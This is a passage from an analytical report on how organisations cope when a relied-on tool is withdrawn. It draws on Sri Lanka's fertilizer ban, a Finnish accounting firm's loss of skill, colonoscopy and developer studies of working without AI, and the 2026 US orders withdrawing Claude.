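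*The Impact of Chemical Fertilizer Ban on the Paddy Sector*, however, compared matched groups of farmers and found no significant effect on yields. It suggests this was mainly because the government reversed the ban so quickly. But comparing farmers within one country can miss a loss that nearly all of them shared, so the national figures are better evidence. They indicate a loss of roughly a quarter to a third.

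Tea output fell by 18%, at an estimated cost of $425 million, though Drechsel and colleagues attribute this partly to the later removal of fertilizer subsidies. The country also had to import 800,000 tonnes of rice and animal feed, which cost more than the $400 million it usually spent on fertilizer each year.

### The ban and the currency crisis

By 2022, Sri Lanka's economy was collapsing and food inflation had reached 90%. The ban did not start the crisis. The pandemic had already wiped out much of the country's tourism income, and the government had been restricting imports since 2020 to save foreign currency. The currency shortage helped bring about the ban and kept fertilizer scarce after the ban ended.

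The ban and the currency crisis both hurt the rice harvest of early 2022, but fertilizer imports had largely stopped before farmers planted the crop, so the ban probably did most of the damage. Exports provide a cleaner comparison. Ghose and colleagues sorted agricultural exporters by how much fertilizer their crops needed. In the year after the ban began, exports by the most fertilizer-dependent firms fell by 35% relative to the others. The currency crisis hit both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference.

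The same economists built a model of the Sri Lankan economy to estimate what the ban would have cost without the wider crisis. The average loss was equivalent to a 7.3% cut in income. Farmers lost about 19.5%, while workers who could move to other industries lost 0.7%. Drechsel and colleagues say the ban's effect on hunger is difficult to separate from the effects of the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the country's general economic decline.

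### When the fallback is too small

Sri Lanka had lost some of its ability to farm without chemicals. Most farmers had little experience of relying on organic fertilizer, and scientists had bred the modern rice varieties to take up large amounts of chemical nutrients, as the International Water Management Institute (IWMI) explains. A small community of farmers still grew traditional rice organically, so the knowledge survived, but traditional varieties covered less than 1% of the country's rice land.

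Even if every farmer had been an expert, the country wouldn't have had enough organic material. Drechsel and colleagues added up the nitrogen in its compost, manure, straw and human waste under two scenarios. The first roughly matches 2021, with everyone using whatever was available. The second assumes a gradual transition from 2021 to 2025, with more waste-collection lorries, more composting plants and 95% of the waste from septic tanks going into compost.

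| | Everything available in 2021 | Transition to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen still missing for rice (tonnes a year) | About 54,000 | About 32,000 |
| Cost of filling the gap with imported seaweed fertilizer | $272 million | $159 million |

The tonnages follow from the study's costs and prices. Rice needed 65,500 tonnes of nitrogen, which imported urea had previously supplied for about $114 million a year. The gradual transition would therefore have replaced only about half of that nitrogen, and importing organic fertilizer for the rest would have cost more than buying urea for the whole crop. The tea, coconut and rubber plantations would also have needed nitrogen.

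Sri Lanka began subsidising chemical fertilizer for rice in 1962, and its population has since roughly doubled, from about ten million to twenty-two million. Farming without chemical fertilizer could work as well as it did then and still not produce enough food for the current population.

An organisation can't tell whether its fallback can grow until it identifies the scarcest thing the fallback needs. The bank whose payment volume doubled needed analysts, and it could train more of them given time. Sri Lanka lacked nitrogen, which training every farmer in the country would not have supplied, so waiting longer would not have brought its fallback up to minimum service. Counting the people who remembered the old method would have made Sri Lanka's position look better than it was.

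Sri Lanka could also buy rice from countries that still used synthetic fertilizer. This works for one country that can pay, but it would not work if every country gave up synthetic fertilizer in the same year.

### A partial cut and a total one

Sri Lanka's experience shows how badly a sudden and nearly complete withdrawal can go, but a smaller cut may do much less harm. When Ghose and colleagues reduced the fertilizer supply in their model by 36%, rice yields fell by 4.7%, maize yields by 8.5% and average welfare by the equivalent of 0.2% of income. The welfare loss from the total ban was about 36 times as large.

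The reason lies partly in the equation that the economists use for crops, which they set out in *Trade Policy and Access to Intermediate Inputs* (2026). With land and labour held constant, it comes down to this:

harvest = constant × (fertilizer)^γ

Here γ measures how strongly the harvest responds to fertilizer. With an invented value of 0.1, a 36% cut in fertilizer reduces the harvest by 4%, but a 99% cut reduces it by 37%. It is plausible that smaller cuts do little damage, since a farmer who is slightly short can skip the fields where fertilizer helps least. But the equation exaggerates the damage when fertilizer is close to zero. It predicts no harvest without fertilizer, although unfertilized fields still grow something.

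The outbreak of the Iran war on 28 February 2026 closed the Strait of Hormuz, beginning a real test of a partial cut in fertilizer supply. Roughly a third of the world's seaborne fertilizer trade passes through the strait. The closure blocked about 21 million tonnes of yearly urea export capacity (Arita, Wang and Glauber, 2026, *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*). Urea prices reached their highest level since 2022 (World Bank, *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*).

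Food supplies held up better than fertilizer supplies. The Food Security Portal (2026) found that by mid-June, staple food prices had not risen with farmers' costs. In September, with the strait still closed, nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels, but phosphate remained scarce and expensive (IFPRI, *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait*, 2026). In October, the UN's food agency was forecasting the second-largest cereal harvest on record, although S&P Global warned of risks to food supplies in 2027 if the disruption lasted (EconoTimes, *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks*, 2026). At the end of October, Middle Eastern fertilizer exports were down by 70% (Rahman, *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*, 2026). Many farmers had probably bought fertilizer for the 2026 harvest before the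 war, so the full effect may not have arrived yet.

Gradual cuts can leave harvests unchanged, at least at first. Our World in Data argues that farmers in many countries could use less fertilizer without producing less food, because they apply more than their crops can take up. Sri Lanka's agriculture department now recommends a mix of 70% chemical and 30% organic fertilizer. Coconut plantations could probably make the deepest cuts in chemical fertilizer, since many are close to towns that produce compostable waste.

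Giving up synthetic fertilizer completely is much harder, even when done slowly. Bhutan began a transition to fully organic farming in the early 2000s, when more than 80% of its farms already used no synthetic chemicals. Nearly twenty years later, it still hadn't finished and had run short of organic fertilizer and trained people. More time would have spared Sri Lanka much of the damage, but Drechsel and colleagues' figures suggest that a complete exit would still have been unaffordable without large changes in what the country grew and ate.

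### Where AI could follow the same path

AI can also expand an activity beyond what people could sustain without it. Suppose the bank's model checks payments so cheaply that the bank starts offering instant transfers, and its volume grows from 300,000 payments a day to three million. If shops and employers come to rely on those transfers and keep less cash in reserve, the minimum service the bank must maintain also rises.

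Growth in output doesn't always have this effect. A company that uses AI to write ten times as many marketing emails could go back to the old number, and few recipients would mind. For fallback capacity, the extra output matters only to the extent that people have come to need it. Synthetic fertilizer helped to feed billions of additional people, who still need that food.

Few uses of AI yet meet a need as hard to postpone as food. Most of the work that AI has added can be delayed, reduced or stopped, and an organisation can often choose which parts to drop. For example, if a software company's AI agents have written more code than its developers could maintain on their own, the company can retire the least useful features first. But it would need to keep the AI running while it did so, which it couldn't do if a flaw or a government order forced it to stop using the AI at once.

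## An accounting firm that removed its automated software

In 2015, managers at a Finnish accounting firm removed a program that their accountants depended on, without realising how much of the work it did. They planned to replace two old accounting systems with one from a different supplier, but the new system didn't cover one specialised task. That task became manual again, and the accountants could no longer do it by hand.

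*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the firm under the pseudonym AccComp. It had nearly 1,000 employees and did the accounting for other companies, including energy companies with large and complicated assets. The program followed fixed rules and was not AI, but it had taken over skilled office work, as AI now does.

### How the researchers pieced it together

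The researchers found the case by chance. In November 2016, they interviewed 13 accountants and managers at AccComp about automation in general, and three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling with work the old program used to do. The researchers then interviewed two managers at the program's maker and a specialist at the national association of accounting firms. In 2017 and again in 2020, they returned to the people most affected. They held 25 interviews with 16 people, totaling about 25 hours.

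The researchers compared what the accountants said with what their managers said and with the software maker's published material, and questioned people again where these didn't match. They avoided the phrase "skill erosion" until an interviewee brought up the idea. Finally, they presented their explanation to four people at two other accounting companies, who recognised the problem. This suggests the explanation makes sense to people in the trade, but not that the same thing had happened at their companies.

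Only four of the people interviewed had felt the loss of skill themselves, and they described events from years before. Nobody had tested their skills before the firm introduced the program or after it removed it. They also wanted the program back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the work was without it. On the other hand, professionals don't usually like to admit that they have forgotten part of their job.

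### What the program did

Fixed assets are things a company keeps for years, such as buildings, machines and vehicles. Accountants spread the cost of each one over its useful life, which they call depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts often differs from the depreciation in its tax return, and somebody has to track the difference.

In an invented example, a client buys a machine for €100,000 and depreciates it evenly in its accounts over ten years, at €10,000 a year. The tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year, or €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years, the accounts show €20,000 of depreciation and the tax returns show €43,750. The accountant has to record the €23,750 gap, assign it to the right machine and update it every year. If nobody does, the books stop matching, and after several years the cause is hard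 to find. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

With the program, AccComp's staff only had to enter each asset's price and choose a depreciation method. It calculated the rest, handled the gaps and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The maker updated it whenever the law changed, and a help function explained each calculation. AccComp used it for seven years, starting in 2008. However, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same case, gives the period as more than a decade.

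### Removing it

Senior managers wanted the whole firm on one standard platform because they expected it to be more efficient. The platform they chose had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants would have to do that work in Excel. The lead author told Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* that the firm expected a fixed-asset accountant "should be able to do this" without the software.

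Before the change, the accountants listed the features they wanted in the new system. The list was incomplete because the old program performed some steps that they didn't know were necessary. One of these was assigning the depreciation gaps to the assets. According to one accountant, the people choosing the features left out what they called a "luxury feature" without realizing it was this step. Similarly, the makers of Fogbank didn't know that its impurity mattered.

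AccComp had appointed one accountant as the program's "key user", who attended outside training and passed on what was new. The accountant disliked the decision to remove the software and left soon afterwards, taking much of the remaining expertise.

For some months, nothing seemed wrong. Then clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. AccComp had to hire consultants from the old program's maker, who reconstructed the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

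The accountants also struggled to explain their own earlier work. When the head of the unit asked one of them where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant answered that they came from the program's report. Skill decay was only part of the problem. One accountant had never managed fixed assets without the program, so she had to learn the work for the first time.

### Two years of relearning

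The accountants opened old client records in an offline copy of the program and compared them with their own calculations. They exported its forms to Excel and tried to reverse-engineer its rules. They studied tax law and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments for help, and wrote instructions for the next person. Managers arranged workshops and made courses at the chamber of commerce compulsory. One accountant, who had mostly done general bookkeeping, now spent most of her time on fixed assets.

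By mid-2017, about two years after the removal, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues don't say whether or when those skills fully recovered. AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again, but this time it wanted the whole team to understand the work.

Withdrawing the program was difficult but feasible, partly because the work could wait. A wrong depreciation figure can be embarrassing and expensive, but an accountant can correct it months later. AccComp also had help that another firm might not have. Its consultants worked for the program's maker, and its best teaching material came from the program itself. If the maker had gone bankrupt, AccComp might have had no consultants to hire. And if AccComp had dropped the program because its calculations were wrong, accountants who copied its rules would have copied the mistakes too.

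### How reliance fed on itself

The researchers explained the loss using system dynamics, a method of mapping how causes feed back on one another. They started from a pattern called "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix weakens people's ability to solve the underlying problem. For example, a tired person who relies on coffee may put off sleeping more.

Fixed-asset accounting was slow and difficult, and AccComp's accountants had two ways to make it easier. They could pay close attention to the work and get better at it, which takes time, or they could hand it to the program, which helped at once. Either way, the burden shrank. But the program almost never made a mistake, so the accountants came to assume that all was well. Their attention then slipped in three ways:

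- They lost track of what the program was doing. They rarely opened the help function that would have shown them.
- They stopped keeping up with the rules. One accountant recalled tuning out during internal training because the program would take care of any changes.
- They stopped checking the results. When the tax office had a question, another accountant simply pasted in the program's answer.

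Skills faded as a result, which made the task harder for anyone who had to do it by hand and so made the program more attractive. The whole loop looks like this:

more reliance → more complacency → less attention → less skill → harder work by hand → more reliance

The managers were part of a second feedback loop. Because the program saved time and the unit performed well, they saw no reason to insist on training. They required the key user to attend outside courses but only encouraged the other accountants to go, and nobody tested what those accountants still knew. This further weakened the accountants' attention.

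The help function may have added to the problem. It was meant to keep users informed, but knowing that an explanation was available made the accountants more comfortable not reading it. A firm that buys an AI tool because it explains its answers could make the same mistake.

The diagram fits the story well, but the researchers chose the pattern after hearing the story and didn't measure how strong or fast any of the effects were. A firm can't use it to estimate how many years it has before its staff lose a skill. One case is also not enough to separate the effects of complacency from those of lack of practice, since an accountant who carefully checked every report but never calculated one might also have become rusty. The NASA simulator study gives some support to the emphasis on attention, but it found only a correlation between pilots' wandering minds and their errors.

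### Why nobody noticed

Before the firm adopted the program, the tax office regularly asked about mistakes in the reports, and answering those questions kept the accountants in practice. The program made far fewer mistakes, so the questions mostly stopped. The accountants correctly concluded that the reports were right, but the lack of questions was no evidence of whether they could have produced those reports themselves.

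Managers had even less evidence that their staff had lost skills. They saw correct reports, satisfied clients and time saved, as they would have if every accountant had remained an expert. The head of the unit knew fixed-asset accounting well and was surprised to learn that her staff didn't. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, said in an interview for *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI* (Athow, 2025) that the program had been "too perfect" for anyone to see a problem.

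Any manager could have exposed the loss of skill by asking an accountant to explain a number, but nobody had a reason to ask while everything was going well.

### Was the skill worth keeping?

In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila says the accounting manager still considers the program highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard. In the 2018 paper, the manager had described relearning the work as perhaps "a good return to the roots", but said profit margins in outsourced accounting were too thin to do without automation.

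His position is consistent, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the program saved AccComp 2,000 hours a year, or 14,000 hours over seven years, and that correcting the errors and relearning the work took 4,000 hours. The firm was then right to use the program. Suppose also that four accountants could have kept their skills by practising for an hour a week, which would have taken about 1,400 hours over the seven years, much less than 4,000. But the firm didn't know that it would lose the program. If it had put the chance at one in five, practice would have saved an expected 800 hours, less than the 1,400 it took. On these numbers, practice is expected to save time overall only if the chance is above 35%. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats the matter as this kind of business decision and analyses which workers a profit-maximising firm would keep engaged in the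 work.

Many skills are obsolete, and keeping them wastes time people could spend learning something more useful. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of changing gears by hand in a car with an automatic gearbox. They argue that losing a skill becomes a problem when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand.

AccComp's accountants were still accountable for their tax reports while they used the program. According to the 2018 paper, Finnish accountants can be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare, and serious misconduct can lead to prison. Even while the program worked perfectly, AccComp's accountants were signing off on reports they couldn't judge, so the skill had a value that the calculation above leaves out. The case for letting the skill go would have been stronger if the law had made the program's maker responsible instead.

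Checking a report may take less skill than preparing one, so an accountant could know enough to be responsible for a report but too little to prepare it without the software. A service can also be essential even if no worker is legally answerable for it. So besides asking who is accountable, a firm has to ask whether anyone would still need the work done if the software disappeared, and who would do it.

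The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, argues that most losses of skill are harmless in the long run, and that reserve skills often need only "exist somewhere in the system". AccComp partly supports this, since the software maker's consultants had the skill and rescued the firm. But inside the firm, one person held much of the reserve skill, and that person resigned. There might also have been too few consultants if all of the maker's customers had lost the program at the same time.

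*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) proposes instead to protect the skills on which personal autonomy and democratic decisions depend. Fixed-asset accounting probably wouldn't qualify, although AccComp turned out to need it. Penttinen told Athow that it is hard to decide which skills to keep because one that seems redundant now may not be later. He suggests that firms consider how likely they are to lose a tool, including through their own decisions. AccComp's own managers removed the program to tidy up their software, although it had never failed and its maker had never withdrawn it.

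## What people could do when AI tools were taken away

The Finnish accountants had relied on their software for seven years when they lost it. Most people who use AI at work have had it for less time, and those who lost it have usually got it back within days or weeks. Researchers have used some of these short losses to measure how well people work without AI, and the most closely argued case comes from colonoscopy.

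### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so finding and removing them helps prevent cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI tools analyse the video as the doctor works and mark possible polyps on the screen. Across 20 randomised trials, they raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

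*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

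| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. If lost skill caused all of this, about six patients in every hundred went home with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. The doctors could still do the examination, so a hospital that withdrew the AI could have kept its clinic open, but with worse results. Whether that fallback would be acceptable depends on the hospital's minimum detection rate.

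Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. In a letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when AI was on. They think doctors may start waiting for the AI's markings instead of searching systematically.

### What else could explain the fall

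The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The later patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustments for age and sex didn't capture.

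The detection rate fell most at the two centres where it was highest at the start. At one of them, it fell about 12 points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will tend to have a lower rate in the next, even if nothing else changes. However, the rate fell at all four centres. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

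The last row of the table shows that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. Their own searching may have deteriorated so much that the AI couldn't make up for it. Or something else about those months, such as the patients or the pace of work, may have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. If the first explanation is right, the randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in their comparison groups had also been exposed to it.

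Some critics accept the result but doubt that it shows a harmful loss. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation", in which doctors get less practice at spotting polyps and give more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed proper trials.

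### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Such polyps are quicker to record than adenomas because they need no laboratory analysis.

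| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both studies.

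The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning and had been in the study for about two years on average by the last phase, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, which may mean they never relied on it. The margin of error for their result also includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. A real decline of three or four percentage points would fit both the Polish and the Norwegian data.

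*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, compared examinations in rooms with and without AI at a Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023. Detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at the start continued to do well. The hospital's doctors alternated between working with and without AI, as the Polish doctors did, so alternation alone can't explain the Polish result. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *Reply to Henry and East*, a response to critics of the Japanese study, says that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, populations and methods to support firm conclusions.

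Training with AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found better results in the later colonoscopies of trainees who had learned with AI, but the study included only six doctors. The colonoscopy research makes a small decline in unaided detection plausible but doesn't establish one, and nobody has shown that a decline would last.

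### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Software developers provided another test. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded. Two groups of economists and business researchers studied the effect through GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Both used a method called difference-in-differences:

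effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

Subtracting the change in other countries removes anything that affected developers everywhere, such as a public holiday.

The two research groups reached nearly opposite conclusions about beginners. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) found that experienced developers' output did not generally fall, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work also rose. This gain then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes because they were slower to notice and correct them.

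By contrast, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that losing ChatGPT reduced developers' output by 6.4%, and that beginners lost the most. Developers' uptake of new programming languages also fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
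| Compared Italy with | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban and four weeks after |
| Measure of output | Whether a developer did any productive work that day | New projects, saved changes and proposed changes combined |

The length of the period without AI probably matters most. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short for software, which developers design, write, test and revise over weeks. A beginner who has just lost ChatGPT might finish some small jobs right away and get stuck on a larger one later.

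A yes-or-no measure can also move in the opposite direction from the amount of work. For example, a developer might normally save ten changes on each of two days out of four, but during the ban save three on each of three days. Active days would rise from two to three, while total changes would fall from twenty to nine.

Neither study shows what a complete loss of AI would have done, even in 2023. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, and could get around the ban with a virtual private network. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians did so, while Bonabi and colleagues concluded that such workarounds made little difference to their results. ChatGPT had been public for only about four months when Italy banned it, so almost every professional developer there had learned to program without it and had had little time to forget how.

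### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

By late 2025, it had become difficult to run experiments comparing people's work with and without AI tools. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced developers take 19% longer on tasks. That August, it began a new experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the work they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

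Many developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR mainly blames developers' higher expectations of AI, but thinks that cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 also contributed to the problem. The measured speed-up was 18% for developers from the first study and 4% for new ones, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR believes the true benefit was probably larger, since the people and tasks that stood to gain most were missing.

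This is evidence that developers were unwilling to work without AI, but METR didn't test whether they had lost any ability to do so. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Having estimated the time by hand, the developer presumably believed the work was still possible. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which suggests the work felt slow and annoying but not impossible.

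Higher pay would help distinguish unwillingness from inability. A developer who refuses to work without AI at $50 an hour but does good work at $150 was unwilling, while one who accepts the money but can't finish the task lacks the ability. METR is considering higher pay for future experiments, as well as shorter, more intensive experiments.

Even able and willing developers may not be enough of a fallback if they work much more slowly without AI. If a task takes two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, a developer working 40 hours a week could finish 20 such tasks with AI but only two without it. A company that needed at least ten done each week would need five developers without AI, instead of half of one developer's time. A skills test would show whether its developers could do the tasks without AI, but not whether it employed enough of them.

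### Four days without a chatbot

In a South Korean study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of language models to go without them for four working days and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Six of the ten were students. The others were a DJ, a content creator, an English teacher and a junior developer.

The participants found the four days frustrating. Web searches took more effort than they remembered, and they underestimated how long tasks would take. Some avoided asking colleagues for help for fear of being a nuisance, although two who did ask found people more helpful than the model. Participants also accepted lower standards. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT revise English emails to a professor, decided that imperfect English would do. But participants understood their work better and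 felt more ownership of it.

Several participants put off work until the study was over. The same graduate student said at the end that it was time to start on the things postponed during the study. People can postpone work for four days but not for a year, so a short trial partly measures how much work can wait. Participants could also have chosen a convenient week. One undergraduate would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due, because they had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted it was possible.

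Oh and colleagues argue that the gaps they saw are signs that people had reorganised their work around a tool, and should not be regarded as skill degradation. That fits most of the diary entries, since someone who finds web searches tedious can still do them. It fits the undergraduate's coding less well, because this student had never acquired the skill. All ten participants said that using language models had got in the way of developing or acquiring skills, though nobody tested their skills.

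### Skills learned with AI help

Controlled experiments have tested whether people keep what they seem to learn while using AI. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports an experiment with 573 business consultants. The consultants worked on data science tasks outside their expertise, some with ChatGPT and some training in it, others without. Those with ChatGPT scored higher on all three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. Afterwards, without ChatGPT, they were no better at answering technical questions. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which strengthens the wearer only while it is on.

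A firm that relied on these consultants for data science would have no fallback from the first day, although its records would show a team doing the work well. The result also complicates the Italian finding that developers with ChatGPT took up more new programming languages, because their activity on GitHub can't show whether they could have used those languages without ChatGPT.

In other experiments, people who lost AI help did worse than people who had never had it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes one in which 168 people worked on reading comprehension problems. Half of the people had an AI assistant, which the researchers later removed. On the last three problems, which everyone did alone, the people who had used AI solved 76%, compared with 89% for the rest. Earlier experiments with mathematics problems showed the same pattern.

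People who had used AI also skipped more problems, about 8% of them, so some of the gap reflects giving up. If a skipped problem counts as unsolved, skipping explains at most eight of the 13 percentage points. At least five points must come from problems they tried and failed to solve, perhaps because they put in less effort.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm in a randomised experiment. People who had used AI did no worse on follow-up questions without it, and those with less education did slightly better than similar people who had never had it. The tasks differed from those in the reading experiment, and how people use the AI may matter as well. In two studies reported in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who kept thinking for themselves during conversations with AI later did better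 without it. That is only a correlation, and people who were better at the task may have been more inclined to think it through.

These experiments measure what people learn or how hard they try soon after using AI, so they can't show what happens to an expert who has used it every day for years.

### What outages show

Outages take AI away from far more people than experiments do, but usually nobody measures how well those people cope. In November 2025, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted services around the world, including ChatGPT. Oh and colleagues cite news coverage of the interrupted work as a sign of how much people relied on language models. The interruptions may equally mean that people preferred to wait for ChatGPT to come back.

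When one AI service fails, the obvious response is to switch to a rival, and one of the Korean participants already switched between ChatGPT and Grok to get a different perspective. The simultaneous outages reported at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in September 2026 would have prevented switching among those three. To learn about fallback capacity from such an event, an employer would need to compare the work its staff finished during the outage with what they finish on a normal day, and check how much of the shortfall they made up later.

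In November 2026, Microsoft 365 was down or degraded for several days, and the FAA imposed its longest nationwide halt to flights since 11 September 2001. Banks, Apple and the railway company Amtrak had failures too. In *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, Allen (2026), an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, blames enthusiasm for AI. Allen argues that executives are making bad decisions, officials have weakened security, and software engineers are losing skill through lack of practice. Allen admits approving code that deserved a more thorough review.

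This admission is believable, and other engineers may recognise it, but it doesn't show what went wrong at Microsoft or the FAA. Several large failures in one month could have unrelated causes, and faulty software changes brought down phone networks before AI wrote much code. Evidence for Allen's explanation would include an incident report that traced the fault to AI-written code nobody had properly reviewed, or records showing that similar faults now take longer to repair because the engineers who understood the system have left. Without such evidence, the November outages don't show that either organisation has lost engineering capacity.

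### From days to years

Short losses of AI mainly show how inconvenient it is to work without it, and at best the first signs of skill decay. They can make withdrawal look harder than it would be, because people are slowest in the first few days, before they have found other ways to work. One of the Korean participants thought people would have started talking to each other more if the study had lasted a year.

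They can also make it look easier, because people postpone what they can't do and still remember how they worked before. In *AI Resilient Future of Work* (2026), described in NYU Tandon's *Research News*, Vedant Das Swain and Koustuv Saha imagine a later stage. In one of their fictional scenarios, a junior compliance analyst who has spent two years reviewing risk assessments drafted by AI struggles to write one when an audit suspends the system. In another, a care home can no longer afford its AI and finds it hard to recover the knowledge behind its old schedules, which was once spread among spreadsheets, handwritten logs and staff. Das Swain and Saha intend the scenarios to help organisations look for hidden dependencies. They didn't run an experiment, and their method doesn't produce a score.

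Pilots had used autopilots for decades before researchers tested how well they flew without them, and no comparable group of language model users exists yet. Staff turnover alone could make a large difference over that time. Suppose a team has 100 people who once did their work without AI, a tenth of the team leaves each year regardless of experience, and every newcomer learns the job with AI:

people who have done the work without AI = 100 × 0.9^(years)

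After one year, 90 of them remain, and a four-day trial would probably go well. After ten years, about 35 remain, and they haven't done the work without AI in all that time.

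## Two withdrawals of Claude ordered by the US government in 2026

Italy's ban cut individual developers off from ChatGPT for a month. In 2026, two US government orders withdrew Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, from organisations that were using it. The first made the US military replace Claude during a war with Iran, and the replacement took about seven months. The second led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer within hours, and they stayed off for less than three weeks.

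### How the military came to rely on Claude

The best-documented military use of Claude was in the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence and targeting that runs on software from the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar and documents onto one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets, and a person checks the markings. The user can then compare the aircraft or weapons within reach, order a strike and watch the result. The language model answers questions in plain English, looks for patterns across thousands of detections and suggests courses of action.

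Claude did not control any weapons. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, described it as sitting "on top" of existing software, more like a chatbot than an agent acting by itself.

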